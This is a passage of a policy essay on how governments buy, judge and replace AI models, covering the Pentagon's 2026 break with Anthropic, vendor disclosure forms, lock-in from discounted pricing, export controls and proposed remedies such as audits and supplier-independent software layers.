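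The Pentagon's position in February 2026 was closer to the second case. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and by May the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Removing Claude from existing systems was a separate and harder problem, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. It is hard to argue that a company is easy to replace and also that its refusal holds the military hostage.

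The real chance of a collective refusal may be higher than 3%, though, because AI companies do not decide independently. They recruit from the same pool of researchers, and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If all the leading companies adopted the same limit, they would be setting national policy without an election. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls this "reverse regulation", because private firms would be regulating the state. The article describes use restrictions as ordinary and legal, but expresses unease about letting them settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

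The limits a company sets on how governments use its models may also not last. Seven AI companies promised the White House in 2023 to test models for safety before release, and Tech Policy Press reports that most had quietly retreated from their pledges by 2025. Anyone who relies on Anthropic to prevent mass surveillance is relying on its future executives as well as Amodei.

The opposite danger is that a government punishes refusals so heavily that no supplier dares to refuse. Competition then no longer protects the public, because five suppliers who all fear being blacklisted offer no more protection than one. Henderson's warning about the next supplier therefore matters even to people who think Anthropic was wrong.

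### The case for legislation

Goodwin and Salem (2026) argued in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that Congress should decide, rather than a cabinet secretary or a company. (An API is the connection through which one piece of software uses another, and it is how most customers reach a rented model.) They found it alarming that Anthropic's resolve, and no law or oversight body, had stood between the Pentagon and autonomous weapons.

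Goodwin and Salem proposed that Congress either bar contractors from supplying AI systems with autonomous-weapon or mass-surveillance capabilities, or make the Pentagon certify that it is not using AI for these purposes. Their precedent was Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, in which Congress restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies. Federal purchasing agencies then wrote detailed rules with public comment. Career civil servants do much of that work, and Goodwin and Salem also valued them because officials who are hard to fire can warn Congress about new uses of AI and object to illegal orders.

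Legislation has the best claim to legitimacy, because elected representatives would debate a general rule in public before anyone relied on it. It would also bind every supplier, so the government could not avoid a limit by changing companies. But a general-purpose model that can summarise a million documents can probably also help to search a million people's records, so the proposal to ban that capability could rule out almost every useful model. The proposal to restrict use avoids this problem, but someone would have to check that the Pentagon's certificates are true. Section 889 was easier to write because Congress could name the companies it was targeting.

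Speed is another problem. Even Goodwin and Salem thought it nearly impossible for Congress to anticipate new uses of AI and legislate quickly, so they wanted civil servants to act as an early warning system. A new statute could also disappoint the people now asking for one. Congress might vote to allow the uses that Anthropic refused, or write broad language that still leaves the decision with the secretary. Two judges read the 2018 supply-chain law, which Congress passed years before anyone was negotiating over Claude, as granting the power to exclude an American company over a contract term.

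Still, Congress is the right body to settle these two questions. The main argument for leaving them to a secretary or a chief executive is that Congress has not acted. Until it does, the least bad arrangement is probably to let the government insist on its terms and let a supplier refuse them, with neither allowed to punish the other beyond ending the deal. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this arrangement harder to maintain.

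### How contracts make policy

Congress has not acted, and purchasing decisions have set policy instead. The clearest example is Hegseth's January memo, in which he told officials what to write into contracts. This set a policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons for every AI company that sells to the Pentagon, without his having to issue a regulation.

Civilian agencies acted even faster. Within days of Trump's post, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others had cut off Claude or started to. The day after the post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. Section 3252, which Hegseth was invoking, gives him no power to exclude a company from civilian agencies.

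By April the policy was softening. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited by the California court, the White House budget office was preparing a way for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk a month earlier. The government may have had good reasons for both decisions, but it never had to set them out for public comment.

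An agency issuing a regulation must normally invite public comment and answer the important objections. People harmed by the regulation can ask a court to strike it down, and the court will examine whether the agency's reasons are sound. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets these requirements, exempts matters relating to contracts and military functions. A separate law requires public comment on significant purchasing regulations, which is why the public could comment on the Section 889 rules, but it does not give the public a say in the terms an agency negotiates with one company.

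Some purchasing policy is made public before it takes effect. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for civilian agencies, published a draft AI clause that would give the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose. Suppliers had the chance to object before it took effect, and they did. But the companies that sell to the government are the most likely to read a draft contract clause, and their interests differ from those of the people an agency might use AI to monitor.

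Signed agreements are harder to see. The Intercept had to sue under freedom of information law to get the contracts behind its September 2026 article "AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal", and it could do so only after they were signed. A lawsuit takes time and money, and most citizens have no reason to suspect that a particular contract is worth the effort.

The ability to contest these decisions is just as uneven. Anthropic could challenge its designation because it was losing business, and it had the money to fight in two courts at once. An American who objects to the surveillance that an any-lawful-use term might permit is not a party to the contract, and would struggle to prove in court that the government had used the model on them.

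## Can a government judge and replace the AI it buys?

Even if a government wins every dispute over how it may use a model, it can still buy the wrong one. Kettl's smart-buyer standard covers the purchase, but a buyer of AI must also be able to replace the product, because a supplier can change a model, raise its price or withdraw it. Public agencies seem to be weakest at judging what they buy. Replacing a model may be easier than it looks, at least for a buyer as rich and determined as the Pentagon.

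### Knowing what to ask for

For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who make policy on AI in British public services or work with it, mainly about local councils and their support for children with special educational needs. The interviews, from the summer of 2025, suggested that councils often adopted AI because they were anxious about falling behind. Councils rarely discussed error rates or what would have happened without the tool. They counted the benefits in hours saved, which seldom turned into money they could spend on something else.

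Seventeen people, found partly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent every council. But their account fits a national figure the researchers cite. Only 2% of staff in local public services have a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6% across the public sector.

One participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary was completely different from the original. If she hadn't read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care. If a council asked only for a tool that saves social workers time, this one would still meet the specification. A better specification would limit how often a summary may contradict the original and leave staff enough time to check.

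Council staff also use AI tools that their council never specified or bought, and purchasing rules don't cover these tools. Some staff paste sensitive case notes into public chatbots, and one participant estimated that well over a thousand council users visit ChatGPT each month.

### Choosing from what suppliers disclose

More than 300 American public bodies use the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors answer 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, data, performance and oversight. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, created it to help agencies decide what to buy. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms and drew on interviews with nine vendors and ten public employees. Two of the researchers scored how much each form disclosed on a scale from 1 to 3.

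Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure but gave no number.

The numbers that vendors did give were hard to use. One reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing", but a buyer can't interpret that figure without knowing what the test contained. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so an agency could not compare two products on the same test. Another vendor reported that its tool cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

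Vendors had understandable reasons for saying so little. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them as advertisements and worried that competitors would read anything more detailed. Many had also built their products on another company's model and did not know what data its developer had used. Such a vendor relies on a company that knows more than it does, just as the agency relies on the vendor, so even a completely honest vendor may have nothing to disclose about the data.

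Kuehnert and colleagues concluded that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. One city employee said a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. Open answers help the city choose, but residents learn less if vendors give the useful ones in private.

A buyer also needs more than one supplier to choose from. Participants in the British study complained that they had few specialist suppliers, and one described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they wanted a feature changed. Lyu and colleagues cite a procurement tracker run by the data firm Tussell, in which Microsoft had over £1 billion in contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir in second place. They add that Microsoft's total far exceeds the rest of the market combined, which is hard to reconcile with the total of £3.35 billion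 that the Open Rights Group paper took from a tracker at about the same time. If the two figures cover the same contracts, Microsoft has roughly 30% of the market, which is a strong position but well short of a monopoly.

### Checking what arrived

An agency that gets no useful test results from a vendor can run its own test. If a council checks 100 of a tool's answers by hand and finds 90 right, the tool's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. If it checks 1,000 and finds 900 right, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. At 15 minutes an answer, the larger test takes 250 hours of staff time, and the council would need to repeat at least part of it whenever the vendor updated the model. Few councils could spare the staff time to do this for every tool, but councils using the same product could share the work.

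Governments have often relied on others to do the checking, with mixed results. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from ProPublica's investigations of how the US government adopted cloud computing. The government relied on supposedly independent assessors to verify cloud companies' security claims, but the companies paid them, so an assessor that failed too many clients risked losing business. A small federal office was meant to ensure that the services were secure, and it became an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. The conflict of interest doesn't prove that any particular assessment was wrong, but a weak reviewing office is less likely to catch a bad one.

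The British and American governments also have their own testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts to break through a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

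So public bodies can test a frontier model quickly and learn things they would not find on any vendor's form. Running such a test can also be cheap. In a similar simulated attack that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on in March 2026, one full attempt cost about £65. The harder part is probably building a realistic test and employing people who can interpret the results. Hacking tests also don't show whether a model can summarise a care assessment for a council. To find that out, someone would have to build tests around ordinary public work, and the public testers would be a sensible choice.

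Testers also need access to the models. For the comparison with Kimi K3, they ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers generally cannot do. The companies presumably cooperated, and a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop. Moonshot, by contrast, planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once a tester has a copy, the developer can't take it back. Public testers may therefore have more secure access to Chinese open models than to the American models their own governments buy. A government could partly fix this by requiring continued access for testers in its contracts, although a supplier with plenty of other customers might refuse.

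### Cheap introductions and lock-in

ProPublica's remaining lesson is that accepting free offers can make a government more dependent on the vendor. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. Agencies that accepted became more dependent on Microsoft, and Dudley sees the same pattern in the Trump administration's AI deals.

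Those deals were almost free at first. Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user through October 2026, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that under the new terms, agencies get 40% off Anthropic's usage prices with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had moved to usage pricing a month earlier. Wilkinson reports that agencies were already struggling with their dependence on promotional prices.

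A buyer is locked in when it would prefer another supplier but stays because switching costs too much. A low first price doesn't prove lock-in, because companies also discount products that customers can't judge without trying. If most agencies renewed at the higher price, that wouldn't prove much either, since they might simply like Claude. Better evidence would be an agency that preferred a rival at the new prices, worked out the cost of moving, and stayed because of that cost. Contracts awarded without competition are also worth examining, because they could be a sign of lock-in. The Department of Health and Human Services has given Anthropic one, which might reflect lock-in or only that officials thought Claude was the best product.

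How much a supplier can overcharge an agency depends on what it would cost the agency to switch. Suppose an agency plans only two years ahead, and switching would cost it $3 million to retrain staff, reconnect its systems and repeat its security reviews. Its present supplier can charge up to $1.5 million a year more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by leaving. If the agency cuts the cost of switching to $1 million, the most the supplier can overcharge falls to $500,000 a year. An agency therefore benefits from lowering its switching costs even if it never changes supplier.

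The October terms require no minimum purchase, which makes leaving easier because an agency can reduce its use of Claude gradually while it tries something else. The agency would still have to do the retraining and rebuilding that switching requires. The discount is a percentage of Anthropic's list price, which could rise. If it rose by two-thirds, an agency with 40% off would pay what a customer without a discount pays today. Usage pricing also makes budgets harder to plan, since a few heavy users can account for much of the bill, as the research firm Forrester has warned.

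### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best available test of whether a government can replace a model it depends on. On 27 February 2026, while US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). Nearly three weeks later, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that even starting the transition would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). One of the first steps was to bring in OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud (heise online, *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*).

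According to Scientific American, this was slow because engineers had to take Claude out of each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data. Each model also makes its own kinds of mistakes, so an analyst who has spent several months learning when to distrust Claude has to learn this again with ChatGPT.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago", and that Maven's users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Pentagon narrowly missed its six-month deadline, which had passed two weeks before he spoke. In October Sankar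 said that the replacement was complete.

If this is accurate, the Pentagon took about seven months to replace a model during military operations. That is fast for an organisation where, as an expert told Scientific American, even installing Microsoft Office takes "months and months and months". It is also evidence against the strongest claims about lock-in.

The evidence comes from interested parties, however, since Michael wrote the memo that justified excluding Anthropic and Sankar works for Palantir. Michael did not explain what the 90% measured, or whether it included the National Security Agency's use of Mythos. He said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Neither preference nor speed measures how often a model makes mistakes about targets. The Pentagon could test that by running the same past cases through all three models.

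One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, rather than the loss of Claude. The portal could not build agents or connect to an email inbox, and a better model would not fix those limits.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Several companies were eager to take over, the order came from senior leadership, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. If Anthropic had instead gone bankrupt or cut off access overnight, the Pentagon would have been without Claude for at least the weeks it needed to begin moving to a replacement. Michael himself said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model".

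### When another government controls the supplier

Customers of Anthropic's most advanced models lost access without notice in June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the suspension on 13 June in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

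In the usual principal-agent problem, a buyer worries that its supplier has different goals. Here an allied government could have had a willing supplier and a good contract and still have lost the product, because the supplier answers to a different state. The damage was limited because the order covered only two models and customers could presumably fall back on older ones. Woodward and Rogoyski also accept that the danger to national security lies mostly in the future, since most attackers still get in through basic failures such as unpatched software. But they expect the danger to grow as governments come to need frontier models for cyber defence.

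### Remedies and what they cost

A government could own the platform and the data and rent only the model, which would avoid the arrangement that Toh and Mullins criticised in Maven. Some British councils already build their own tools for children's services, and interviewees in *Fault Lines* said these usually fit local needs better than the big companies' products.

The main requirement is skilled staff, whom councils struggle to hire. The strongest objection is that the state may build something worse than what it could buy. The Pentagon's own models attracted few users before it rented better ones. Some people also distrust state-run models because they fear bias or surveillance. These objections apply much more to building models than to owning data. Keeping records in a form any supplier can use and maintaining its own set of test cases are the least expensive steps for an agency, and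 probably the most useful.

**Designing for replacement.** *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes placing every commercial model behind a layer of software that the state controls. The layer would convert each model's output to a common format, apply the military's own rules, record what happened and send important decisions to a person. If a supplier changed its policy or withdrew, the military could connect another model without rebuilding the rest of the system. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers test whether the mission could continue without any one supplier.

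The government would have to build the layer and keep a second model approved and tested, so it would pay for some capacity it hoped not to need. A common format may also prevent staff from using whatever one model does best. Wei and Shu have not tested their design, and they are promoting their own framework, whose details they keep secret. The most serious objection is that the design helps only if the government controls the layer. Maven already has a layer of this kind, but it belongs to Palantir.

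**Guaranteed access and pooled computing.** Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI companies negotiate guarantees of access, share capability with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. A promise from Anthropic would not have helped in June, because an American company has to obey an American order. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, which could also break it. But a treaty that required six months' notice would give an ally roughly the time the Pentagon needed to replace Claude. The ally would probably have to offer something in return.

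Pooling computing power across countries would cost far more. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems, and the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If a group of countries matched the leaders' spending this year and then kept its budget fixed, in three years that budget would cover only between 1/8 and 1/43 of the cost of keeping up. The group would also have to agree on who gets to use the computers first in an emergency.

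It is much more realistic to pool enough computing to run open-weight models trained by others. No foreign government can switch off a copy already on a country's own machines. The best open-weight models are weaker than the closed ones, as the test of Kimi K3 showed, and many come from Chinese companies, which US allies may be reluctant to rely on. Even so, a weaker model would be much better than none as an emergency reserve.

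**Private audits under public oversight.** Agencies that can't test products themselves could require an audit from a private firm that a public body licenses and supervises. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend independent audits, along with pilots and testing, because vendors' reports give so little detail. The public body could choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all vendors, to avoid the conflict of interest that ProPublica found in cloud computing. The fee would burden small companies most, making it harder for them to compete with Microsoft.

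One objection to using licensed auditors is that it adds another third party, as Arizona did when it outsourced its contracting. An agency that can't judge an AI model may not be able to judge the model's auditor either. Supporters reply that licensed auditors spread out the power over oversight. This is a serious argument after the Anthropic dispute, because a government that did all the testing itself could fail a company it wanted to punish. An unfair verdict would be easier to expose if there were several auditors.

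This works only if the public body can repeat some of the audits. If it rechecked one in twenty at random, an auditor that faked ten reports would have about a 40% chance of being caught. That would be a real deterrent if the penalty were losing its licence. If budget cuts removed the staff who do the rechecking, the chance would fall to almost zero, but the certificates agencies receive would look the same.
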